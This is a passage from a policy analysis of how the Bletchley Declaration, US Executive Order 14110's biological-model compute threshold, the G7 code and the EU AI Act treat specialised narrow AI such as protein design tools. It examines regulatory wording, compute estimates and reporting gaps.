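The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made this case before the guide came out. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) proposed that "AI safety" should cover four kinds of harm: accidents (such as self-driving car crashes), misuse, supply-chain harm (such as poor working conditions), and structural harm (such as the concentration of economic power). They argued that a system's risk depends closely on where people use it and does not simply grow with its technical ability. A program well behind the frontier can still discriminate when an employer uses it to sift job applications.

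They also objected to the word "frontier", because there was no agreed test for it and the frontier keeps moving. They feared that a definition based on extreme risks would leave out every existing system. The guide partly addressed this concern by including models that match today's best. It did not address the main objection, since a recruitment program remained outside the scope.

Others repeated the complaint once the guide appeared. Infosecurity Magazine reported criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Allan Nixon of the think tank Onward, and Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities: election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and risks to creators of intellectual property. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether losing a healthcare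 plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for an elderly man.

These critics were arguing about the bottom row of the diagram, where officials had put the systems they considered less harmful. Someone worried about protein design tools would argue about the top left corner, and would want to know which specialised models are dangerous and what governments should do about them. A summit could therefore satisfy one group and disappoint the other. Davies and Birtwistle did not discuss biological models, though the "wide variety of AI systems" they wanted in scope could include them. Their point about context also fits the drug-discovery experiment, in which the same program was useful or dangerous depending on what its users asked it to find.

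The government replied that other forums were already handling the everyday harms. In the guide, it named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, along with national measures such as its own white paper. It wanted the summit to add to this work without duplicating it. Some outsiders agreed that a narrow agenda was reasonable. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, told the Science Media Centre that the scope was "appropriate". The think tank CFG found the focus on frontier AI understandable but warned policymakers not to neglect older kinds of system.

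The reply was stronger internationally than at home. Frank at CSIS pointed out that nine of the countries at the summit, including China, Kenya and Indonesia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. The summit therefore included governments that the other forums left out, but those governments had no seat at most of the forums to which Britain was referring the everyday harms. Edwards objected that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". At the November hearing, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes in an election campaign. Mian did not know, and said the government would address the question in its response to the white paper consultation.

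The UK government's summary of the events before the summit says that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, but also raised disinformation, fraud, job losses and bias, which do not come only from the most advanced AI. Officials made some room for these subjects. At a summit session on how AI might affect society, government researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Clifford told the MPs that he considered bias a safety risk, and the new AI Safety Institute made effects on society one of its four priorities for testing. These steps added to the harms that officials considered but did not extend the work to other kinds of systems, so bias in a leading chatbot became a matter for the institute while bias in a simple recruitment program stayed with the existing regulators.

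## The narrow AI clause in the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mentions narrow AI once, in a clause in the fourth paragraph.

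The Declaration is not legally binding. Governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and each may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. *The Bletchley Declaration*, a legal commentary (O'Keeffe, 2023), calls it a voluntary commitment. The clause did not change any company's legal duties, but it records which systems a large group of governments, some of them rivals, were willing to describe as risky.

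### What the clause covers

The governments wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They took the frontier to mean highly capable general-purpose models and, between two dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The words "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" follow the second dash.

The summit guide had placed dangerous narrow AI alongside frontier AI. The Declaration makes some narrow AI part of the frontier itself.

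How much specialised software this includes depends on whether "which match or exceed" applies to narrow systems as well as general ones. If it applies only to general models, a protein design model counts whenever it is relevant and could cause harm, even if it is old or weak. If it applies to both, the protein model also has to match "today's most advanced models", and it is unclear from the text which models those are. They could be other protein models or general models such as GPT-4.

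The table shows what each interpretation would mean for three programs: RFdiffusion, which was new in 2023; ESM-1b, which Meta had already replaced with ESM-2; and the drug-discovery program that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules. All three are assumed to be relevant and able to contribute to harm, though this is doubtful for ESM-1b.

| What a narrow system has to match | RFdiffusion | ESM-1b | Drug-discovery program |
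|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the test is only for general models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 at everything | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 at the narrow system's own task | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The best specialised models in its field | Yes | No | Unclear |

The clause would cover nothing if it required a narrow system to match GPT-4 at everything, since a system that could do so would not be narrow. Comparing the two only at the narrow system's own task would have excluded very little in 2023, because a dedicated protein model could do things with proteins that GPT-4 could not. But that test would get stricter as general models improved. A protein design model could stop counting as frontier AI because a general model had become better at its task, even though the protein model was no less dangerous than before.

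The most natural meaning of "frontier" is the leading edge of a field, so a protein model would be compared with the best protein models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) uses the term this way for both general and specialised domains, and sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. But this interpretation would miss older tools that are still dangerous. Urbina and colleagues, for example, did not need a state-of-the-art program to generate VX.

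The wording and the likely drafting history both suggest that the "match or exceed" test applies only to general models. Without the words between the dashes, the sentence is almost identical to the UK government's definition of frontier AI, in which "match or exceed" describes general-purpose models. Someone seems to have inserted narrow AI into the middle of that definition. This reading also fits the summit's diagram, where a narrow system only had to be dangerous.

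Two arguments support the other reading. The British definition has "and match or exceed", whereas the Declaration has "which match or exceed", and "which" can refer to everything before it. It would also be strange to describe an outdated program as being at the frontier. These arguments seem weaker, but the Declaration has no glossary or explanatory notes to settle the matter.

"Today's" is ambiguous too. If it means 1 November 2023, the standard stays at the level of GPT-4, and fairly ordinary later models will meet it. If it means the day someone reads the text, the standard keeps rising. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the frontier as "constantly moving", which supports the second reading.

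The phrase "capabilities that cause harm" sets a low bar for narrow AI. A recruitment program that discriminates against women causes harm, so the clause could cover the everyday systems that officials had kept off the summit's agenda. The word "relevant" presumably prevents this, though the text doesn't specify what a system must be relevant to. The next few sentences of the paragraph do more to exclude such systems, because they refer to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and express special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Those fields clearly include protein design models but not recruitment programs.

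### Where the clause came from

The UK had put narrow AI into the text by 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quote a draft from that date, sent to the governments and others due to attend. The draft attributed the risks mainly to the most advanced general-purpose systems, and sometimes also to narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities". The summit guide from September used much the same words, so the idea of including narrow AI almost certainly came from the UK.

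Unlike the final text, the draft describes narrow AI as an addition to the frontier rather than part of it. The quoted sentence also lacks the final text's "match or exceed" test, though the draft may have contained one elsewhere.

Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. No public record appears to show who rewrote the clause or whether another government asked for the change. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted the agreed approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, including its attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. They report no request from the Commission about narrow AI.

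Negotiators softened the language throughout the Declaration, so the change from "dangerous capabilities" to "capabilities that cause harm" was probably not a decision about narrow AI in particular. The draft referred to developers of "potentially dangerous" capabilities, which the final text calls "potentially harmful", and the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models became the "most significant" ones. The word "dangerous" doesn't appear in the final Declaration. The draft's warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" became a milder phrase about "unintended issues of control". Most of these edits only changed the tone, but the one in the narrow AI clause also lowered the standard for inclusion, since many more systems are harmful than dangerous.

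### Whether the pledges reach narrow AI

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention narrow AI after its fourth paragraph. Most of its specific pledges concern "frontier AI", so they cover a protein design model only if that term has the broad meaning given in the clause.

| Pledge | Wording on scope | Does it reach a protein design model? |
|---|---|---|
| General cooperation between countries | "the broad range of risks posed by AI" | Yes |
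| Closer cooperation, with more countries | Risks "most likely found in relation to frontier AI" | Only if it counts as frontier AI |
| Developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | Only if it counts as frontier AI |
| Openness about plans to manage harmful capabilities | "all relevant actors" | Probably |
| National policies, including more transparency | "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | Only if it counts, and for transparency only if its developer is private |
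| An international research network | "frontier AI safety" | Only if it counts as frontier AI |

Taken literally, the Declaration extends these pledges to some narrow systems. It describes the "frontier" of AI as including them, and nothing in the later paragraphs suggests that "frontier AI" means something else. The October draft kept narrow AI outside the frontier, so the same pledges would not have covered it.

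However, the UK government was then using "frontier AI" to mean only general-purpose models. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a supplement to the October discussion paper, calls this "the government's chosen definition". A delegate who had read the British papers could easily have taken the pledges to be about models like GPT-4. A document's own definition should normally take priority over one from a separate paper, so the broader reading, which includes narrow AI, is the better one, though it may not be what most delegates had in mind.

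The passage on developers can be read as covering specialised models. It refers to people who develop frontier "capabilities", not frontier models, and a laboratory with the world's best protein design software could be said to have developed such a capability. The passage singles out systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful", without requiring them to be general. The safety testing and evaluations it suggests are also possible for a protein model.

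The transparency part of the policy agenda fits narrow AI less well because it mentions only private developers. Companies build the leading chatbots, but academic laboratories make many biological design tools, including RFdiffusion. The declaration separately encourages "all relevant actors", which could include those laboratories, to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" potentially harmful capabilities, but it lets them decide how much openness suits their circumstances.

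None of the pledges is designed for specialised models. For example, the governments did not promise to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to discuss when researchers should publish the weights of a biological model.

### What the summit examined

The main background paper for the summit was the UK government's discussion paper, published on 25 October. It was not a statement of government policy, and eight outside experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on it. Officials reprinted the summit's scope diagram but left out AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 because these systems "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks". Excluding the systems for being narrow is not evidence that they were safe.

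This exclusion was hard to maintain in biology. In the section on dual-use science, meaning research that people can use for good or harm, officials began a passage with the words "While our focus is on frontier AI" and then described what biological design tools, including AlphaFold2, could already do.

The part of that section on future capabilities covers only frontier models, which it predicts will have more knowledge, reason better and make complex plans, and may explain experiments with images and video. The only prediction involving design tools is that frontier AI might eventually have similar abilities. This was a significant gap, because much of the concern about design tools was about what later versions could do. Delegates who read the paper would have learned something about the tools of 2023 but very little about how quickly they might improve.

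Officials did use other narrow systems as evidence about AI in general. They cited DALL·E 2 to show how fast the technology was advancing, although they had excluded its successor from the paper. Their list of notable achievements from 2022 and 2023 includes a specialised system's discovery of new methods for multiplying matrices. In the section on loss of control, their examples of misaligned systems already causing harm are recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. These examples reasonably support the claim that AI can advance quickly or go wrong. They are weaker evidence about large language models, and they suggest that narrow systems deserved more attention in their own right.

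Delegates held eight roundtables on the first day of the summit. Four were about the risks from misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and the effects of AI on society. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government published a short summary of each roundtable, and none mentions narrow AI or biological design tools.

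The session on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, was the most obvious place to discuss narrow AI. According to its summary, "GPT4 and equivalents" make it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. In Sandbrink's terms, this is a worry about lower barriers. The summary does not mention specialised tools raising the ceiling of harm for people who already have the skills.

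The summary also makes a stronger claim than the discussion paper published a week earlier. In that paper, officials wrote that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. The roundtable summary cites no new study to justify the stronger claim.

Some of the other discussions would also apply to specialised models. The summary of the session on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warns that nobody can withdraw an openly available model with dangerous capabilities after its release, which is equally true of a protein design tool. The session for scientists, chaired by the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, noted that "model size matters" in deciding what to release. Size is a poor guide for specialised models, since a small one could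 be dangerous within its field.

These summaries are brief lists of key points, so somebody may have raised narrow AI without it being recorded, but it was at most a minor subject. The Chair's Summary of 2 November, which is much longer, doesn't mention narrow AI either. The closest it comes is a suggestion that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch", which could apply to a specialised program running a power grid. The summit's practical results, a plan for testing new models and a scientific report led by Bengio, were both about frontier AI.

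Official accounts of the Declaration also left out the clause. A UK government (2023) press release on the day described an agreement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (Scully, 2023), a ministerial statement to Parliament on 9 November, similarly described the Declaration as "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI".

At least one specialist also read the Declaration as about general models. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, welcomed its emphasis on evaluating AI, "especially for powerful, general-purpose systems". But the Declaration's passage on evaluation covers powerful and potentially harmful systems whether or not they are general. Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked with Zeng on the 2026 report that defines frontier AI to include specialised domains.

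## The biological model threshold in the US executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an order that set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that stand for proteins, DNA or RNA. Companies had to report to the US government on any such model if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The British summit guide had given bioengineering models as an example of dangerous narrow AI, but no way to tell which ones were dangerous. Developers could check whether a model crossed the American threshold by calculating the number of operations used to train it. The reporting requirement was also legally binding, unlike anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

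### The definition and the thresholds

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) placed the duty on companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally through self-supervision
- has tens of billions of parameters or more
- can be used in many different contexts
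- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could do so after easy modification.

The order's examples of dangerous tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the order's definition if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security explained in the center's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a set of expert notes on the order, that this is because anyone with a copy of a model can often train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars.

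This definition is close to the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper that left narrow models out. Both require a general model and make danger part of the test, so the test is hard to apply in advance. The order avoided this problem by telling the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if its developer used "primarily biological sequence data".

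The biological threshold, 10²³ operations, was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Regulation* had estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost $100 million or more. At the same price per operation, 10²³ would cost about $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. Tim Fist, a co-author of the July paper, calculated in the CNAS notes that the smallest cluster subject to this requirement could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. That cluster would pass the biological threshold in under an hour.

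Models trained mainly on biological sequences do not fit the order's own definition very well. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, one of the largest at the time, shows where the difficulties lie:

| Part of the definition | xTrimoPGLM-100B |
|---|---|
| Broad data | Only if "broad" can mean broad within biology |
| Self-supervision | Yes |
| Tens of billions of parameters | Yes, 100 billion |
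| Wide range of contexts | Many protein tasks, but nothing outside biology |
| High performance at seriously risky tasks | Unproven |

A model could also cross the biological threshold but be too small for the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires "tens of billions" of parameters. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI, puts all known protein sequences at about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with only 12 billion parameters would cross the threshold after one pass through those sequences.

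It seems better to read the thresholds as a temporary substitute for the definition than as an additional requirement. The order applies the interim reporting duty to "any model" above a threshold. If a model also had to meet the definition, the biological threshold would cover almost nothing, because a model trained mainly on biological sequences has hardly been trained on the broad data that the definition requires. Officials would have had no reason to write a separate clause for biology if it covered nothing.

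The Commerce Department was less clear. Its September proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes the duty as applying to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, which suggests that both tests apply. But the department also promised "a separate survey" for models above the biological threshold and did not question whether they were foundation models. Fist did not question this either. He read the clause as an attempt to capture more "narrow" models in biology, which he thought made "a lot of sense".

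If the thresholds did replace the definition, a company had to report on a harmless protein model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations, but not on a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²². CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that biological models would receive more oversight than general ones. That is true of models trained with equal compute, but the leading general models used far more compute than the leading biological ones, and the duties above each threshold were the same.

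### What a company had to report

The order listed three kinds of information, which companies had to provide on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned work on training these models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to find flaws or provoke dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make it safer.

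The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The interim list suited chatbots much better than protein models, which cannot look for software flaws or copy themselves. Only the item on biological weapons clearly applied to both, and even that item concerned whether a model lowers the "barrier to entry" for non-state actors. The list did not cover an increase in the maximum possible harm, the danger that Jonas Sandbrink associated with design tools.

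The questions about who possessed a model's weights and how the developer protected them were also of little use for biology. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the biological models in its survey had freely available code and weights. For such a model, a developer could truthfully answer that anyone might have the weights and that it took no measures to protect them.

Many of these developers were also not companies. The duty to report large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", whereas the duty to report models mentioned only companies. This suggests that a university laboratory did not have to report a protein model, even one well above the threshold. The omission mattered little at the 10²⁶ threshold, since only large companies could afford to train such a model, but at 10²³ it left out some of the most likely developers.

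### The Defense Production Act

The order required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. According to the Federal Register notice, the Act allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, so Biden did not need a new law from Congress. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

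The government used the Act to collect information, not to license models. Scharre pointed out in the CNAS notes that companies did not need approval to release a model, and that the order left open what would happen if officials thought a company's precautions were inadequate. The order's requirements were much weaker than the licensing that *Frontier AI Regulation* had discussed.

Most of the Bureau's justification in the proposed rule had little to do with biology. The Bureau argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on dual-use foundation models, so the government needed to know that these models were available, reliable and secure. Its last reason applied more clearly to biological models. The Bureau said the country had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups that might use dual-use foundation models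 to develop weapons. The Act counts homeland security as part of national defence, which gives this reason a legal basis.

### xTrimoPGLM-100B and the limits of American reach

When Biden signed the order, at least one biological model was already over the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B on about a trillion protein tokens. With 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹² tokens, the formula gives:

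C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations

The formula's estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations is six times the threshold. The hardware provides a rough check. Epoch AI reports that the developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At their rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The estimate implies that they averaged about 18 per cent of their top speed, somewhat below the 30 per cent that Fist considered typical. The model would fall under the threshold only if the average had been below 3 per cent. The true total may well be higher than the estimate, because the developers wrote in July that training was continuing.

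Tsinghua and BioMap almost certainly had no duty to report their model, the only one that Epoch AI singled out as exceeding the biological threshold. The order did not say how its duties applied abroad, but the proposed rule of 2024 limited them to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and people in the United States.

The order did address foreign models by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. Fist noted that American firms had at least 70 per cent of the cloud market, so such reports could have revealed a good deal. But the interim threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster, with no lower threshold for biological models. A foreign laboratory could have rented American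 chips to train a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B without triggering a report. The omission is understandable, because Biden based this part of the order on a national emergency over cyberattacks, but it meant the government would hear about large biological models only from American developers.

### How many models were near the threshold

Epoch AI surveyed biological sequence models to find out which ones the biological threshold would affect. Its researchers searched the scientific literature, the leaderboards of common benchmarks, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They catalogued nearly a hundred models, recording what data each one used, what it was for and whether its weights were public. They then estimated training compute where they could, and plotted 46 systems from 2018 to 2023.

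Over a dozen biological models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. They came from universities and companies, and Meta's ESM-2 was among the largest. The compute used to train biological models had grown by 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years, about as fast as for language models and faster than for image recognition. At that rate, a laboratory whose latest model used a tenth of the threshold would pass it in about a year.

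The growth figure depends on which models are included. The models varied so much in size that a single growth curve fitted them badly. Epoch AI therefore left out the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each year's models and fitted a curve to the rest, which gave growth of between 8.7 and 10.4 times a year. It acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the cut-off. The result describes only the larger models, but those are the ones that matter for a compute threshold. A shortage of data was unlikely to stop this growth immediately, since public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, nearly ten times as many as the largest training runs had used.

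In the summer of 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters. Former Meta scientists had founded the company to continue the ESM series. The launch announcement, now available as Biohub's *ESM3*, gives the model's training compute as more than 10²⁴ operations, over ten times the threshold. The company believed that no biological model had been trained with more compute.

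EvolutionaryScale promised in the announcement to keep government informed of its work. Its chief scientist, Alex Rives, said in Tech Brew's *A new AI startup from ex-Meta researchers is creating proteins* (2024) that the company had been in touch with "the right people in the US government" about its plans. The company also had outside scientists review the model, and limited what the model could do with proteins related to viruses. Rives did not say whether the contact with government was a report under the order or a voluntary briefing. Either way, it was the sort of early conversation that the order was meant to bring about.

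### Galactica and the word "primarily"

The biological threshold applied only to models trained on "primarily" biological sequence data. The order does not define "primarily", but it presumably means more than half. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model could therefore be trained on a huge amount of biological data without anyone having to report it.

A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold, typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. All the known protein sequences, at an average of 200 amino acids each, would make up about 1.4 trillion of those tokens, or 14 per cent of the data, which is far from a majority. But the formula assigns the same compute to every token, so the developer would use about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations on proteins alone. That is 14 times the biological threshold and more than twice the compute used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B.

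Galactica-120B, a language model for scientific work that Meta released in 2022, was an early example of such a mixed model. Its training took more than 10²³ operations, and its data included two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq, alongside a much larger amount of text. Epoch AI concluded that it probably fell outside the reporting duty. Galactica shows that the order's wording left a gap, but not that a model in the gap was dangerous or could match a dedicated protein model. Epoch AI says only that such mixed models "may" equal or surpass the smaller biological models that a company would have to report.

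Another model in the survey was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that researchers had fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. Most of its training data was still text, so the word "primarily" also left fine-tuned language models like this one outside the biological threshold. Sandbrink had expected that such models might become the best design tools.

Deleting the word "primarily" might have meant that every chatbot trained with more than 10²³ operations needed a report, because large collections of internet text contain some biological sequences. That would have made the general threshold pointless. It would have been better to count only the operations spent on biological sequences and require a report when those exceeded 10²³. The hypothetical model with 14 per cent protein data would have been well over that limit, while an ordinary chatbot would usually have stayed under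 it.

The term "sequence" is also ambiguous. ESM3 was trained on the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, and its developers converted each structure into a string of letters the model could read. It is unclear whether such a string counts as "biological sequence data". If it does not, a developer could avoid the threshold by training mostly on protein structures.

### Tools the threshold missed

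In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) gives a compute figure of 1.38 × 10²³ operations for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, which puts it just over the threshold. AlphaFold 3 mainly predicts protein structures. Rivera's figure for RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, is 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/400 of the threshold. Rivera considers RFdiffusion potentially the more hazardous of the two and concludes that compute is a poor proxy for risk.

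| Model | Training compute (operations) | Did the reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | No, far below the threshold |
| Galactica-120B | Over 10²³ | Probably not, mostly text |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10²³ | Unclear, partly because it also learned from structures |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10²³ | No, developed in China |
| ESM3 | Over 10²⁴ | Probably |

The clause also did not cover the drug-discovery program that Fabio Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules. Fist cited that experiment in the CNAS notes to show why a threshold for narrow biological models was sensible. But the program worked with small molecules, not proteins or DNA, so the biological threshold would not have applied to it however much compute its makers had used. The order had no lower threshold for chemistry.

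Other parts of the order applied regardless of model size. The Department of Homeland Security had to report on which types of AI model might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and recommend how to regulate those models. The Department of Defense had to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on AI and biosecurity, including the risks from generative models trained on biological data. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether AI systems could produce biological or chemical threats.

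The most practical measure concerned synthetic DNA. The White House science office had to draw up a framework for screening orders, and agencies that funded life-science research had to require grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. CSET called screening an important safeguard that experts had recommended for nearly two decades. Screening works regardless of which tool produced the design. CSET noted that the rule's weakness was its reliance on federal grants. It would cover most biological research, but not a lone attacker who spent private money at a company that didn't screen.

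### Why 10²³?

The order gives no reason for setting the biological threshold at 10²³ operations or the general threshold at 10²⁶, and no official appears to have publicly explained the biological one. According to Scharre in the CNAS notes, administration officials said they chose 10²⁶ to capture future systems but no existing ones. Leaked information put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the number served that purpose.

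xTrimoPGLM-100B had already passed 10²³, so the same reasoning does not lead to that figure. Officials may have missed the model, which its developers had described in a preprint only that July, or they may have looked mainly at American models. Epoch AI estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B took a few times as much compute to train as ESM-2, which would put ESM-2 near the threshold. A figure just above the best American protein model would have made sense as a counterpart to 10²⁶, but this is a guess.

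Officials could also have started from 10²⁶ and reduced it to allow for the smaller size of biological models. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler, reports that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Dividing by 100 gives 10²⁴, so a threshold of 10²³ was ten times stricter than this comparison suggests. The paper casts doubt on any such number for these tools, because data quality matters more than compute and researchers have not established that the tools improve predictably with compute. It presents a slightly stronger case for a threshold for large models like ESM3, which have many uses in biology, though the evidence for that was also thin.

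The order's timetable suggests that the 10²³ threshold was a placeholder. The order set the threshold immediately, but gave Homeland Security 180 days to work out which kinds of model were risky and the Defense Department 120 days just to sign the contract for the National Academies' study. The Secretary of Commerce was to update the technical conditions regularly and could have used the results of this work to choose a better test.

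The proposed rule of September 2024 left the number unchanged without explanation and deferred biological models to the separate survey, for which it gave no date. Its formal text contained only the threshold of 10²⁶. That made the Bureau's estimate of the burden easier to defend. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the limits for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". A duty that began at 10²³ operations could soon have reached start-ups. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, as Rivera records.

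## The G7 code of conduct and the EU AI Act

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for "advanced AI systems" on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 9 December. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, neither text has a clause for dangerous narrow AI. The best protein design models can probably still count as advanced AI systems under the G7 code, but they almost always fall outside the AI Act's two main routes to regulation.

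### "Advanced AI systems" in the G7 code

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out of the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on AI that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It recommends 11 actions to developers. A shorter companion document, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, sets out the same 11 in less detail. Both are for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". In the code, these include "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The word "most" was added late. The earlier *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* referred only to advanced systems "such as foundation models and generative AI".

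This wording does not require a system to be general. Foundation models and generative AI are only examples, and a specialised model can be either. RFdiffusion is generative AI because it generates protein structures, and xTrimoPGLM is both generative and a foundation model.

It is unclear which systems count as "most advanced", because the code has no threshold and no glossary. As with the Bletchley clause, the comparison could be with GPT-4, which would probably exclude protein models, or with other systems in the same field, which would include the best protein models. Comparison within a field seems better, since no common scale exists for ranking a protein model against a chatbot. It would also require little of the developer of a harmless protein model, because the code calls on organisations to act in proportion to the risks and only "when and as applicable".

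The G7 code applies to the most advanced AI systems, whereas the Bletchley clause, on its most likely reading, covers narrow systems that could cause harm. The drug-discovery program that Urbina and colleagues redirected could contribute to harm, but it was hardly among the most advanced AI systems of its day, so the G7 code probably does not cover it.

Unlike the guiding principles, the code names the risks that developers should test for. The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" who want to develop, design, acquire or use weapons. It also includes offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. The reference to weapons design fits specialised tools well, while the emphasis on barriers fits chatbots better. Lower barriers are again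 only an example, however, so a developer could also test whether a model increases the maximum possible harm.

Some of the 11 actions, including outside testing before release and public reports on what the model can and cannot do, would work for a protein model. Others, such as watermarking content and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, are written for chatbots or image generators. The code also calls on developers to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised release, but it includes no guidance on when to publish weights deliberately, which is the more common question for academic biology tools.

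Universities can endorse the code, since the G7 invited organisations from academia, civil society and the public sector as well as companies. This is an advantage over the US executive order, whose reporting duty for models mentioned only companies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* later addressed the same principles to a wider group of people and organisations, but did not change which systems count as advanced.

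### Two routes into the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law that sorts AI systems by use. The first draft did not include general-purpose models, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. ChatGPT's popularity then took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). A model with thousands of uses had no obvious place in the law, so the legislators added a second set of rules for general-purpose models.

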